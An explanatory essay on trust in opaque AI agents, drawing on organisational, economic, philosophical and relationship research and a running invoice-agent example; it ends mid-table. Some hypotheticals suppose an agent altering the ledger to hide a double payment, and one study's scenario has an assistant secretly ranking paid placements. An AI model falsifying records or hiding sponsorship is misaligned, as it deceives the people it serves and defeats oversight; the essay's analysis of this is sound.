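# Trust as Willingness to Be Vulnerable: What Sustains Dependence on Opaque Agents

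## What does it mean to trust by accepting vulnerability?

Trust is a relation between two parties, one of whom depends on the other for something and cannot be sure of getting it. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and management scholars long used the word for different things, such as a character trait, a calculation of odds or a property of institutions. In an influential account from 1990s research on organisations, to trust is to be willing to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The party that trusts is the trustor, and the party it trusts is the trustee.

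The account is useful wherever people depend on agents they cannot fully check, as patients depend on surgeons and employers on their staff. People usually support this dependence by watching what the agent does (observation), looking at how it has done so far (track record), and making it answer for its conduct and bear consequences (accountability). AI systems are now the trustee in some of these arrangements. They differ from surgeons and employees in that their users mostly cannot find out why they act as they do, and their makers can change them while people are using them.

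Most of what follows uses the example of a firm that lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent reads each bill, matches it to an order and sends the money, a job a clerk used to do.

### The definition of 1995

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wanted to define trust for a practical reason. American companies were moving to self-directed work teams (27 percent of them, in a survey the paper cites), and supervisors of these teams could no longer watch everybody, so something had to replace supervision. Mayer and his colleagues proposed that trust is one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will perform a particular action that matters to the trustor, and it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

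Vulnerability means that the trustor has something important to lose. Mayer and colleagues regard this as their critical addition to Diego Gambetta's earlier definition, which is otherwise similar to theirs. They also define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable, not the act of taking a risk. A finance director who has decided to let the agent pay the bills but has not yet switched it on already trusts it, though she has risked nothing so far.

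The expectation is about a particular action, so anyone who claims to trust somebody must be able to say what they trust them to do. The firm expects the agent to pay the right supplier the right amount, and to do so only once, but it may have no view on whether the agent could negotiate a discount. The action must also matter to the trustor. If the agent only chose the typeface of the payment slips, the firm would not need to trust it, even if its choices were erratic.

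The clause about monitoring is the easiest to misread. It does not require that the trustor be unable to watch. It requires that the willingness not hang on watching. A director who lets the agent pay only while a clerk approves every transfer is showing her trust in the clerk. (What supervision does to trust over time is a further matter.)

Mayer and colleagues add a condition outside their definition of trust: the trusted party must be identifiable, and the trustor must perceive it as acting and reacting with volition. They contrast this with a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not such a party. Researchers dispute whether an AI agent is more like an employee or the weather in this respect, and the 1995 paper, which is about people at work, does not settle the question.

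### From propensity to feedback

Mayer and colleagues built a model around this definition to explain where trust comes from and what it leads to. The model begins with the trustor. People differ in how readily they trust others in general, and they call this stable trait the propensity to trust. It matters most at the start, when the trustor knows nothing about the trustee. At the extremes, some people repeatedly trust in situations where most others would not, and some withhold trust whatever the circumstances.

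Next come three qualities that the trustor perceives in the trustee:

- **Ability** is skill within some domain. A company may rely on a gifted analyst for technical work and still not let him telephone an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. The standard case is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
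- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone wholly committed to profit at any cost has principles, but most trustors would not count that as integrity.

A similar list appears in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. The three point out in a footnote that Aristotle traces a speaker's standing with an audience to intelligence, character and goodwill.

The three qualities can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. A mentor may be brilliant and honest but have no attachment to the protégé, who will then think twice before confessing a mistake. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works can damage the protégé's career. Mayer and colleagues do not say how low one quality can fall before the others no longer make up for it. They guess that integrity matters most early on, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties,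 while evidence of benevolence builds up only through dealings with the trustee.

In this model, a trustee's real qualities, its trustworthiness in the strict sense, affect trust only to the extent that the trustor notices them.

In the model, the trustor compares trust with perceived risk, which covers the stakes and the odds of gain or loss apart from any beliefs about the particular trustee. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the trustor acts on it, for instance by handing an important account to a subordinate. If not, the trustor keeps the account. Mayer and colleagues call acting on trust "risk taking in relationship" to distinguish it from trust itself. A manager can therefore trust a subordinate equally on Monday and Tuesday but delegate only on Monday, because more money is at stake on Tuesday.

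Finally, the manager sees whether the subordinate handled the account well or badly, and revises her view of his ability, benevolence or integrity depending on what she thinks caused the result. In this model, outcomes change trust through these three perceptions, not directly as earlier writers had supposed, so a manager who attributes a failure to bad luck has no reason to trust him less.

The loop starts awkwardly, because an employee who has had few dealings with a manager cannot judge the manager's benevolence and may have to make himself vulnerable first to find out. Mayer and colleagues admit that this early step resembles blind faith. They also chose to limit the model to one trustor and one trustee, in one direction, inside an organisation. The paper is entirely theoretical, offering six propositions for others to test but no unit for comparing an amount of trust with an amount of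 risk.

### Cooperation, confidence and predictability

Much of the paper's value comes from distinguishing trust from cooperation. Two employees may work together smoothly because a powerful manager will punish either of them for harming the other. Neither needs to trust the other, because neither feels at risk, though an onlooker would take their cooperation for trust. People can also cooperate without trust when nothing important is at stake, or when the other party's own interests plainly lead it to do what they want.

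Mayer and colleagues borrow a distinction between confidence and trust from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon, and never considers taking one, is confident. A person trusts when they see that things could go wrong, have an alternative, and go ahead anyway. By this standard, many people who use software every day do not trust it, because they have never considered that using it could turn out badly.

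Predictability is not enough for trust, although it is the quality most easily mistaken for it, particularly in machines. The paper's best example is a superior who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can forecast the reaction to bad news with near certainty, so they keep the bad news to themselves. Similarly, an invoice agent that reliably paid every bill twice would be perfectly predictable but useless. The trustor needs to expect conduct that serves the trustor.

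Three years later, in *Not so different after all*, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), who came from several disciplines, tried to state what the various fields had in common. They define trust as a psychological state, the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. They agree with the 1995 paper on the main point, that trust is neither a behaviour, such as cooperating, nor a choice, such as taking a risk. It can, however, lead to both and result from both.

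The 1998 definition, however, refers to favourable expectations in general instead of a "particular action", and it omits the clause on monitoring and control. It also combines favourable expectations with willingness to be vulnerable, though someone can have the first without the second. A director may expect the agent to get nearly every payment right and still be unwilling to expose the firm to the few it gets wrong. A survey that measured only her expectations would wrongly count her as trusting the agent. The older definition is more exact for dependence on agents that nobody can fully watch, because it explicitly addresses monitoring and control.

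### The trust game

Willingness is hard to observe. Mayer and colleagues thought researchers would need surveys to measure it and should measure risk taking separately, from behaviour. Economists mostly skipped the surveys and measured behaviour, using an experiment that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) described in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*.

Two strangers receive $10 each. The first may send any part of it to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The second then chooses how much to return, if any. If she sends all $10, she ends with $15 if he returns half of the resulting $30, and with nothing if he keeps it all. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who foresaw this would send nothing.

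In the original experiment, however, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, $5.16 on average. *Reciprocal Motives*, a later paper on the same game, reports that 28 of these players sent more than $1, and that 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent.

The game fits the 1995 definition rather well. The first player freely chooses to make herself vulnerable, moves first, and ends up worse off if the other player takes advantage of her. Berg and colleagues also ruled out reputation (the players meet once), contracts and threats of punishment as other reasons for sending money. EconPort's handbook entry on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, adds that the procedure kept everyone's decisions completely anonymous.

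Because the game excludes any shared past, future or sanctions, it shows how people treat a stranger, which in the terms of Mayer and colleagues is mostly propensity to trust. It reveals little about why people keep depending on an agent they know. Repeated versions of the game address that question more closely. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, draws on earlier work in which players shift from general trust to trust based on evidence once they have information about their partner.

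The amount sent is an imperfect measure even of trust in strangers. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, review an experiment by James Cox that compared the ordinary game with a version in which the second player could return nothing. First players sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 when no return was possible, so about 60% of the transfer may be generosity. The $2.34 difference is a better estimate of trust, but the order in which people play the two games can affect what they send.

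First players also don't behave much like investors. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that those in the first study lost money on average. In *The determinants of trust*, which used large representative samples from six OECD countries, participants' expected returns accounted for only a small part of the variation in what they sent.

A careful study measures the attitude of trust, the act of trusting and the trustee's perceived qualities separately. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,637 participants. Before the first player decided how many points to send, the second player wrote her a message, with or without the help of an AI writing tool. The researchers recorded the points sent, the first player's stated trust, and her ratings of the writer's competence,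 benevolence and integrity. In the second experiment, first players sent more points after messages written without AI, while their stated trust did not differ. The effect was tiny and the trustee was always human, but the result suggests that how many points people send and how much trust they report need not change together.

### A number for vulnerability

A little arithmetic supplies the missing unit, at least roughly. Suppose that depending on an agent gains the trustor *G* if the agent does what the trustor expects and loses *L* if it does not, both compared with not depending on it at all. Let *p* be the probability of success. The average result is then

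*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

and this is positive only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

The right-hand side depends only on the stakes. It is the probability of success that the agent has to exceed before dependence pays.

Suppose each correct payment by the invoice agent saves the firm $10 of a clerk's time, and each wrong one costs it $990 in lost money and time spent chasing it. The threshold is 990/1,000, or 0.99, because one wrong payment uses up the savings from 99 correct ones. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the firm loses an average of $10 per invoice. Raising its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 99.5%, turns that loss into an average gain of $5 and makes delegating the work worthwhile.

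Laboratory games require a much lower probability that the trustee will be honest. In an early version of the trust game by David Kreps, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe, the trustor gains $10 if the trustee honours the trust and loses $5 if he abuses it, so trusting has a positive expected gain when the probability of honesty is above one in three. In another version, the trustor can keep 10 or trust and get either 15 or 8, which gives a threshold of 2/7, about 29 percent. Someone's readiness to trust at these thresholds doesn't show whether she would trust at a threshold of 0.99.

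The threshold also depends on the task. For small bills, where a mistake costs only $40, it falls to 0.80. A firm could sensibly give the agent the small bills and keep the large ones for the clerk without changing its opinion of the agent. This example expresses the 1995 model's comparison of trust and perceived risk in dollars.

The translation is loose because the formula assumes that the firm cares only about its average result and can absorb a $990 loss whenever one comes. It also treats trust as only an estimate of *p*, whereas people seem to care about how they lose. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, whose experiment Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, asked trustors for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would take the chance. People demanded a higher probability when another person would decide the outcome than when a lottery with the same payoffs would, a pattern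 economists call betrayal aversion.

Later figures make the pattern look less uniform. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, participants demanded average odds of 53.5 percent to trust a person and 49.4 percent to take the equivalent gamble. Individually, 44.6 percent of participants wanted better odds from the person, 32.1 percent from the gamble, and the rest made no distinction. So two directors with the same estimate of *p* and the same stakes might still decide differently.

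In practice, the firm never sees *p*, only its own estimate. If it believes the agent is right 99.5 percent of the time and the truth is 98 percent, it will keep losing money without realizing it until somebody adds up the errors. The match between how far someone trusts an agent and how well the agent performs is called calibration, and a threshold of 0.99 leaves very little room for error.

### Opaque models and retrained ones

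Older payment software follows rules that people wrote, so a programmer can usually trace a wrong payment to a line of code. Current AI agents run on neural networks, which calculate their results using a huge number of learned values called parameters. Training sets these values through many small adjustments, and no single parameter stands for a rule about invoices. An engineer could print out every parameter and still not learn why an agent treated a supplier's second bill as a duplicate of the first.

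An agent is opaque to a person to the extent that the person cannot find out why it acts as it does. The same agent can therefore be more opaque to one person than to another. The developer's researchers can run tests on the model's internals that the firm's bookkeeper cannot, and the bookkeeper may have no access to the parameters because the developer keeps them secret.

The firm can watch every payment leave its account without learning the reasons, which is a different problem from the one Mayer and colleagues had in mind when they wrote about monitoring. This matters at the feedback step, where a trustor has to decide what a bad outcome reveals about the trustee. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the agent may have misread one smudged digit, or it may mishandle every supplier with a foreign bank. The first explanation should hardly change the firm's estimate of *p*, and the second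 should change it a good deal, but the bank statement looks the same in both cases.

Retraining means changing a model's learned parameters after people have begun to use it. Developers do it to add skills or correct faults. Because the same parameters serve many tasks, a change aimed at one kind of answer can unintentionally alter others. Retraining is one kind of update. Developers can also replace the model or change its settings or standing instructions. Any of these updates may leave the product's name and screen unchanged.

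Suppose the invoice agent has made 5,000 payments and its developer then retrains the model. The new version may be better, worse, or equally good on average but prone to different mistakes. The 5,000 payments are evidence about the old parameters. How far that evidence applies to the new ones depends on how much has changed, which the firm can't easily know. In the 1995 model, the trustor uses the outcome of one dealing to update their view of the trustee before the next. This assumes that the trustee stays much the same between dealings, as an employee normally does over a weekend.

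## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Mayer and colleagues require only that the trustor perceive volition in the trustee, whether or not it has any. A finance director who sees her invoice agent as something that makes choices meets this condition, even if she is wrong. Her colleague, who sees the same agent as an elaborate calculator, does not, so he can take a chance on it but not trust it. Psychologists can therefore study trust in machines without settling whether machines make choices. Philosophers have mostly asked whether the director's attitude makes sense or mistakes one kind of thing for another.

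### Good will and betrayal

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about. She can't always watch over her stamp collection, so she sometimes has to leave it with somebody. In her view, she trusts that person only if she counts on their good will, which leaves her open to betrayal, whereas mere reliance would leave her open only to disappointment. Her example of reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Since people can also merely rely on each other, Baier's distinction between trust and reliance does not simply separate people from machines.

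Richard Holton (1994), in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*, argues that trust differs from mere reliance in the trustor's attitude. To trust someone is to rely on them from a "participant stance", the attitude people take towards those they deal with as fellow persons. It includes a readiness to feel betrayed if the other person lets them down and grateful if they come through. A driver may be furious with a car that won't start, but she doesn't normally think it has wronged her. Holton also denies that trust needs a prior belief that things will go well. A student who shuts her eyes and lets herself fall in a drama exercise can decide to trust the others to catch her without first believing that they will.

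Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, draws on this tradition to argue against the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines call for "trustworthy AI". He gives five conditions for trust. The trustor has confidence that the trustee will do something, believes it is competent to do it, is vulnerable to its actions, may feel betrayed if it doesn't do it, and expects it to act from a certain kind of motive. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three conditions but argues that it can't meet the last two.

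He argues that a computer that won't turn on, a lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work don't betray anyone. To show why motive matters, he borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but if they know his reasons, the employer can disappoint them but not betray them.

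Ryan thinks an AI agent is in no better position than this employer. The thought that someone is counting on it cannot move it, because it feels nothing and its decisions do not matter to it. Other philosophers base trust on what the trustee ought to do, but Ryan thinks this requires a trustee that can be responsible for its actions, which AI cannot be. The only account that fits AI is the "rational" one, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, and Ryan says this is just reliance. He wants the field to talk about reliable AI and keep the word "trust" for the people and organisations behind it.

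Suppose the invoice agent sends $4,000 to the wrong bank account. By Baier's standard and Ryan's, it has only failed, not betrayed anyone. Now suppose it pays a bill twice and alters the ledger so that the totals still match. If a clerk did this, his employer would feel betrayed, and with good reason. By the same standards, the agent has still only failed, because it had no good will to withdraw. If anyone betrayed the firm, it was a person at the developer who, say, knew about the fault and sold the agent anyway. On Holton's account, though, if the director resents the agent itself, and not just the mess it made, she was treating it as a party she could trust. Whether resentment is a fitting response to software remains open.

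Parts of Ryan's case are dated. He writes that artificial agents act on criteria or rules set by their designers, which describes older payment software better than a trained neural network. He also limits himself to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and an agent built on a general-purpose language model fits that label poorly. But his argument rests mainly on the claim that nothing matters to the agent, not on the rules. Learning its behaviour from data does not by itself make a machine care about anyone.

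A stronger objection is that the good-will test sets too high a standard for people. Ryan's examples are mostly about partners who stay faithful and friends who keep secrets. But a clerk may pay invoices correctly because he wants his salary, with no particular feelings about the firm. By the good-will test, the director merely relies on him. Much of what the 1995 paper calls trust at work would also count as mere reliance, because its definition does not require benevolence. If Ryan is right that AI cannot care, nobody can trust an AI agent the way they trust a friend, but it is less clear that firms ever wanted that kind of trust in their accounts department.

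### Trust without good will

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen (2022) drops the good-will requirement. To trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it while no longer asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope if she stops wondering whether it will hold and thinks about her next move. People trust online calendars and search engines in the same way. Nguyen thinks objects can even betray us, much as our own memory can, because we made them part of how we think and act when we stopped questioning them.

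On this view, whether the invoice agent's error is a betrayal depends on whether the director has stopped checking its payments. If the agent pays a bill twice in its first week, while she is still checking every transfer, it has failed but not betrayed her. The same error is a betrayal in Nguyen's sense if she stopped opening the payment log in March and finds in June that the agent has been paying one supplier twice ever since.

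Unlike Ryan's account, Nguyen's explains why people feel let down by devices they have built their lives around. It fits less well with the 1995 model, in which someone who no longer thinks about the danger is confident rather than trusting. A director who accepts the risk of wrong payments but still audits the agent every month trusts it by the 1995 definition, but hardly at all by Nguyen's. Nguyen does not think unquestioning trust is always wise, and warns of a kind of gullibility in which people build outside things into their own thinking too quickly.

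The computer scientists Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose a different solution in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They accept Baier's point that we merely rely on a stool to hold our weight, because we attribute no intent to it. But they argue that people do attribute intent to AI models, even though the models are tools, so "reliance" is the wrong word for that relationship. In their account, as in the 1995 paper, whether a relationship counts as trust depends on how the trustor sees the trustee.

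Jacovi and colleagues define trust in a model as trust *to a contract*, which means that a person believes the model can keep the contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Someone who sees no risk therefore does not trust the model in this sense. The contract can be any behaviour the person counts on, written down or not, though Jacovi and colleagues want developers to make it explicit.

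Contracts can be narrow. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals which kinds of case it tends to get right, a user can reasonably trust its answers on those. Similarly, a firm might trust an agent that handles foreign invoices badly to pay domestic ones.

This gives the most usable test of betrayal in the invoice case. Suppose the contract says that the agent pays each valid bill once, to the account on the order, and keeps a true record. If the agent cannot read a faded scan and leaves the bill for a person, it has let the firm down without breaking the contract. Paying a bill twice or altering the ledger would break it. Jacovi and colleagues say a trustor feels "betrayed" when expected behaviour turns out to be an illusion, but their account does not require the agent to intend harm.

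They also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is warranted if it comes from the model's actual ability to keep the contract, so that changing this ability could change the trust. It is unwarranted if it comes from something else, such as an attractive interface. They cite an experiment in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. Unwarranted trust can still turn out well, since a director who trusts her agent because its dashboard looks expensive may happen to have an excellent agent.

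Jacovi and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much someone trusts the model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure the trust again.

If the director rates her trust at 6 out of 7, and still rates it at 6 after a month with a version that makes ten times as many mistakes, little of her trust was warranted. This test only works if she can discover the mistakes within the month. If they take three months to show up in suppliers' complaints, her rating will stay the same because she has no evidence of them, even if she would respond at once to an error she could see.

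Their definition of trustworthiness is weaker when applied to agents. They say that a person's trustworthiness depends on both capability and intent, and that even an able and willing person can fail because of a cold. They think AI is simpler because it has no real intent and its capabilities are "well-defined". That is fair for a model that does one job and has a good test set, but doubtful for an agent that is perfectly capable of keeping honest books and, in some circumstances nobody has identified, doesn't. For such an agent, "capable of keeping the contract" has to mean something like "will in fact keep it", and an engineer cannot establish that by inspecting an opaque model.

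Jacovi and colleagues agree with Ryan on more than their vocabulary suggests. Both hold that AI has no real intentions. Jacovi and colleagues say that when people trust a model because they trust its developer, this is trust between people, by proxy. Ryan says much the same about eBay, where users trust the company to deal with fraud and merely rely on its algorithms. They still disagree about whether to use the word "trust" for the machine itself. Ryan thinks doing so misleads people about what AI can do and lets companies avoid responsibility. Jacovi and colleagues think people treat AI as having intentions anyway, so a theory of trust in AI should start from there.

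### Experiments with artificial trustees

*Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020) reports what was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first trust game to use robots and AI as trustees. In April 2019, 1,077 American online workers imagined having $1,000 and decided how much to give an opponent, knowing that the experimenter would triple the gift. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six opponents, three named Michael and three nicknamed jdrx894, with or without a label.

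| Label | Average given to "Michael" | Average given to "jdrx894" |
|---|---|---|
| "a robot" | $459.80 | $540.33 |
| "an artificial intelligence" | $454.50 | $492.78 |
| none | $415.95 | $489.08 |

The researchers had predicted that people would give less to robots and AI, but they found no significant difference between the labels (*p* = 0.123, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in eight). The name made a clearer difference. Opponents with the nickname received an average of $507, compared with $444 for those called Michael.

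This result is now mainly of historical interest. The participants gave away imaginary money, years before most people had talked to a modern chatbot. The researchers never told them that the unlabelled opponents were human, so the study did not directly compare machines with people. They also did not check whether participants had noticed the labels. It is also unclear what participants thought an AI would gain by keeping the $3,000.

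In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) recruited 400 US residents, representative of the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, and gave each of them 10 tokens worth a penny apiece. They told participants whether the other player was a human or an AI agent, whether it was a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who wants what's best for itself, and whether its skill at the game was 1 or 10 out of 10.

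Participants sent an average of 5.58 tokens to humans and 4.89 to AI agents. The whole gap came from players described as cold and selfish, among whom humans received 4.85 tokens and AI agents 3.47. Among players described as warm, humans received 6.31 and AI agents 6.32. Warmth affected trust in AI agents more than trust in humans, while skill had a similar, small effect on both. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected skill to matter most for AI and warmth to matter most for humans.

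Warmth here is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. So the participants judged the AI by its apparent good will, which Ryan says it cannot have, and punished the lack of it more heavily than they did in a human. This is compatible with Ryan's view that such trust is misplaced, since Ryan doesn't deny that it happens. The experiment also produces part of its result by stating that the AI wants something. People might not think an invoice agent wants anything unless someone suggested it. The sums were tiny, and the interaction between warmth and type of player only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04).

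Samson and Zaleskiewicz mention an earlier study by Langer and colleagues that bears more directly on betrayal. Participants worked with a human or an automated assistant that screened job applicants. When the assistant violated their trust, they lost more trust in the human than in the machine. This is consistent with people feeling betrayed by humans but only disappointed by software, though trust in the human also started higher and so had further to fall.

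Researchers can ask about motives more openly in a questionnaire than in a game. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested a widely used 12-item scale on which people rate statements such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 to 7. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read a short story about an AI application. The first study varied how well the application performed, and the second varied its integrity. In one story, an AI assistant helps someone pick a phone plan. In the poor-performance version, the plan has bad reception and too little data. In the low-integrity version, the assistant puts companies that paid for placement at the top of its list without telling the customer.

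Trust in the phone-plan assistant averaged 5.03 when it performed well and 3.38 when it performed badly. It averaged 5.09 when the list was honest and 2.83 when it was secretly sponsored. Trust fell by roughly 1.6 to 2 points in the other applications, which included a self-driving car and a medical app. People evidently respond to something like dishonesty in a machine, but the phone-plan story doesn't isolate that response, because the customer with the sponsored list also paid more than necessary. Ryan could add that the dishonest party is the company that sold places on the list.

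Participants' general readiness to trust other people mostly did not predict their trust in the application. Their readiness to trust machines predicted it more consistently, though not in every condition. If trust in AI were simply trust in people directed at a machine, one would expect readiness to trust people to be a stronger predictor.

McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version of the scale for repeated use, with statements that the user is confident in the assistant, that the assistant is reliable, and that the user can trust it. They left out statements about integrity and deception because those contributed less statistically. Scores on the short scale still differed between honest and dishonest assistants. But researchers cannot use a low score to distinguish failure from betrayal, or roughly, whether the user thinks the assistant makes mistakes or works for someone else.

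### Use without trust

In both of these studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the application. This result does not justify inferring trust from use. McGrath and colleagues caution that people do not always act on their intentions, and the participants could refuse an imaginary assistant without losing anything, which real users often cannot do.

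*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) defines reliance as a decision or action that takes an AI's recommendation into account, and trust as a willingness to rely under risk. It cites older research in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. That comparison can affect what operators do only if they can do the job by hand.

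*When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026), a blog post, describes trust in AI falling as use grows. It reports that 46% of software developers actively distrust the accuracy of AI tools, and that about 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. Trent's explanation for why developers use the tools anyway is that they save time. Trent does not name the surveys, so these figures are only a rough indication. They also concern different things, since someone can distrust a company and think its product is accurate.

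That explanation does not require trust in the tool's accuracy, as the threshold from the previous section shows. Suppose a suggestion from a coding tool saves a developer 15 minutes when it is right and wastes 5 minutes when it is wrong, the time she takes to check and discard it. Using the tool saves time overall as long as it is right more than 5/(5 + 15), or 25%, of the time. She can expect it to be wrong more often than not and still use it all day, because checking removes most of her vulnerability.

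A lack of alternatives also lowers the threshold. When the firm still had a clerk who could process a bill for $10 of his time, the invoice agent had to be right more than 99% of the time. Suppose the firm has since let the clerk go, and an outside bookkeeper would charge $210 per bill at short notice. Each correct payment by the agent now saves $210, and each wrong one costs $790 more than the bookkeeper would have, so the threshold falls to 79%. An agent that is right 98% of the time used to lose the firm an average of $10 per bill compared with the clerk, and now saves it an average of $190 compared with the bookkeeper. The director keeps using the agent because replacing it has become expensive, even though it is no more accurate and she thinks no better of it.

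Employer mandates separate use from trust more completely, because someone other than the user decides that the system will be used. If the firm orders its bookkeepers to send every bill through the agent, their compliance is evidence of what they think will happen if they refuse, and like other cooperation under threat of punishment, it can happen without trust. A bookkeeper may use the agent every day and still show that she doesn't trust it by checking its work against a private spreadsheet.

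Habit is harder to classify. A director who has clicked "approve all" every morning for a year without thinking about it trusts the agent by Nguyen's definition but not by the 1995 one. A survey of only how often she uses the agent cannot distinguish her from a director who has weighed the risk and accepted it, or from one who would stop using it if she could. The survey would also have to cover whether she checks the agent's work, whether she could stop using it, and what she would lose by stopping.

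Even a direct question about trust may need more than one answer. Peters and Visser draw on research suggesting that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so someone can have a fair amount of both. McGrath and colleagues' ratings fell into a trusting group of statements and a distrusting one, though they could not rule out that the split came only from wording some items negatively. If the two are separate, a developer who depends on a coding tool and says she distrusts it may be describing her position accurately.

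## What keeps a person willing to go on depending on another?

A bookkeeper whose employer requires her to use the invoice agent will keep using it whatever she thinks of it, but the director who chose it can cancel at the end of any month, so if she keeps it, she has some reason other than an order. Psychologists have studied this kind of voluntary dependence mostly in couples and among colleagues, so nearly all the evidence concerns human trustees, and parts of it apply poorly to software.

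### Predictability, dependability and faith

*Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) divides trust between partners into three components, each extending further beyond the partner's past behavior than the one before.

Predictability is confidence in specific behaviour, and it requires only a consistent record of that behaviour. A woman whose husband has come home by six every weekday for months expects him by six today.

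When a woman judges whether her partner is dependable, she is judging his character, and she needs evidence from occasions when he could have hurt her by letting her down. His getting home on time reveals little about his character if the last bus leaves his office at half past five, but more if he left a party early because he had promised to be home.

Faith is a person's confidence that another will go on caring for her in circumstances neither of them has faced, such as a long illness. Kept promises make this more plausible, but no number of them can establish it, because they were kept in other circumstances.

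The 1985 paper also introduced a questionnaire in which people rate 17 statements about their partner. In York University's copy, one of the dependability statements is about believing the partner's excuses even when they sound unlikely, and one of the faith statements is about feeling secure with the partner in unknown situations.

Rempel, looking back after forty years in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, says that the study behind the questionnaire had far too few participants and that its results were preliminary. But *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, a dissertation with 605 participants, found the same three components. So did Campbell and Camanto (2025), in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, using a slightly different selection of statements.

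The evidence is weaker for the idea that trust grows as a relationship goes on. John Holmes, one of the 1985 team, argued that it has to grow because partners have more to lose as their lives become entangled. Campbell and Camanto compared 387 people in relationships of under six months with 460 people in relationships of over five years. Trust was about equally high in both groups, and if anything slightly higher in the new relationships. Many couples who lose trust will have split up before five years, which should have made trust look higher in the long relationships. Campbell and Camanto did not follow the same couples over time, so they can't say how trust changed within any one relationship.

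They suggest that the questionnaire measures how comfortable people are with their current vulnerability, not how vulnerable they are. A rating of 6 out of 7 may cover a shared holiday after two months, but a mortgage and two children after ten years. *The Concept of Trust in Newly-formed versus Long-term Romantic Relationships* (Camanto, 2023) had raised another possibility, that trust means something different to new couples, but the later analysis found essentially the same three-part structure in both groups.

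The same gap could appear in a survey of the director. She might rate her trust in the invoice agent at 6 in the first month, when it can spend $500 at a time, and still at 6 three years later, when it can spend $50,000 and she depends on it far more.

### How people interpret a bad day

Whether trust survives the disappointments of a long relationship seems to depend heavily on what people think those disappointments mean. Rempel describes a two-year study of couples in which changes in trust depended more on the motives people attributed to their partners than on how the partners behaved in a conflict. Those who could credit a partner with good motives, even when they thought the partner had behaved badly, tended to gain trust. This fits the feedback step in the 1995 model, where a bad outcome affects trust only through the trustor's explanation of it.

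In an earlier experiment, 82 couples discussed a difficult issue and then rated moments from the recording. Beforehand, some recalled a time when their partner had responded to their needs, some recalled a time when their partner had let them down, and the rest recalled neither. High-trust couples gave their most positive ratings after recalling a disappointment. Medium-trust couples were warier. After recalling a good experience, they rated their partner's behaviour more positively than the control group did, but judged the motives behind it more negatively. The experiment had only about nine couples for each combination of trust level (three) and type of recall (three), so its more detailed findings need replication.

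In the control group, medium-trust partners also criticised each other openly, while low-trust partners kept quiet and thought worse of each other in private. Silence can therefore be a sign of low trust. If a firm's bookkeepers have stopped complaining about the invoice agent, they may trust it or have given up on it.

Rempel also holds that trust falls more easily than it rises. Someone who already trusts a partner almost completely can come to trust them much less but only slightly more, however kind the partner is. One affair can destroy trust that took ten years to build, and almost no single kindness can create that much trust at once.

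### Stages that a relationship may never reach

In the mid-1990s, Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker proposed a stage model for professional relationships. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes it alongside competing models.

| Stage | What the trustor relies on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus-based | The other party gains more by behaving well than by cheating | Incentives, penalties, a reputation the other party could lose |
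| Knowledge-based | The trustor can predict how the other party will act | Repeated dealings in varied circumstances |
| Identification-based | Each party wants what the other wants and can act on the other's behalf | Shared goals and values, and an emotional bond |

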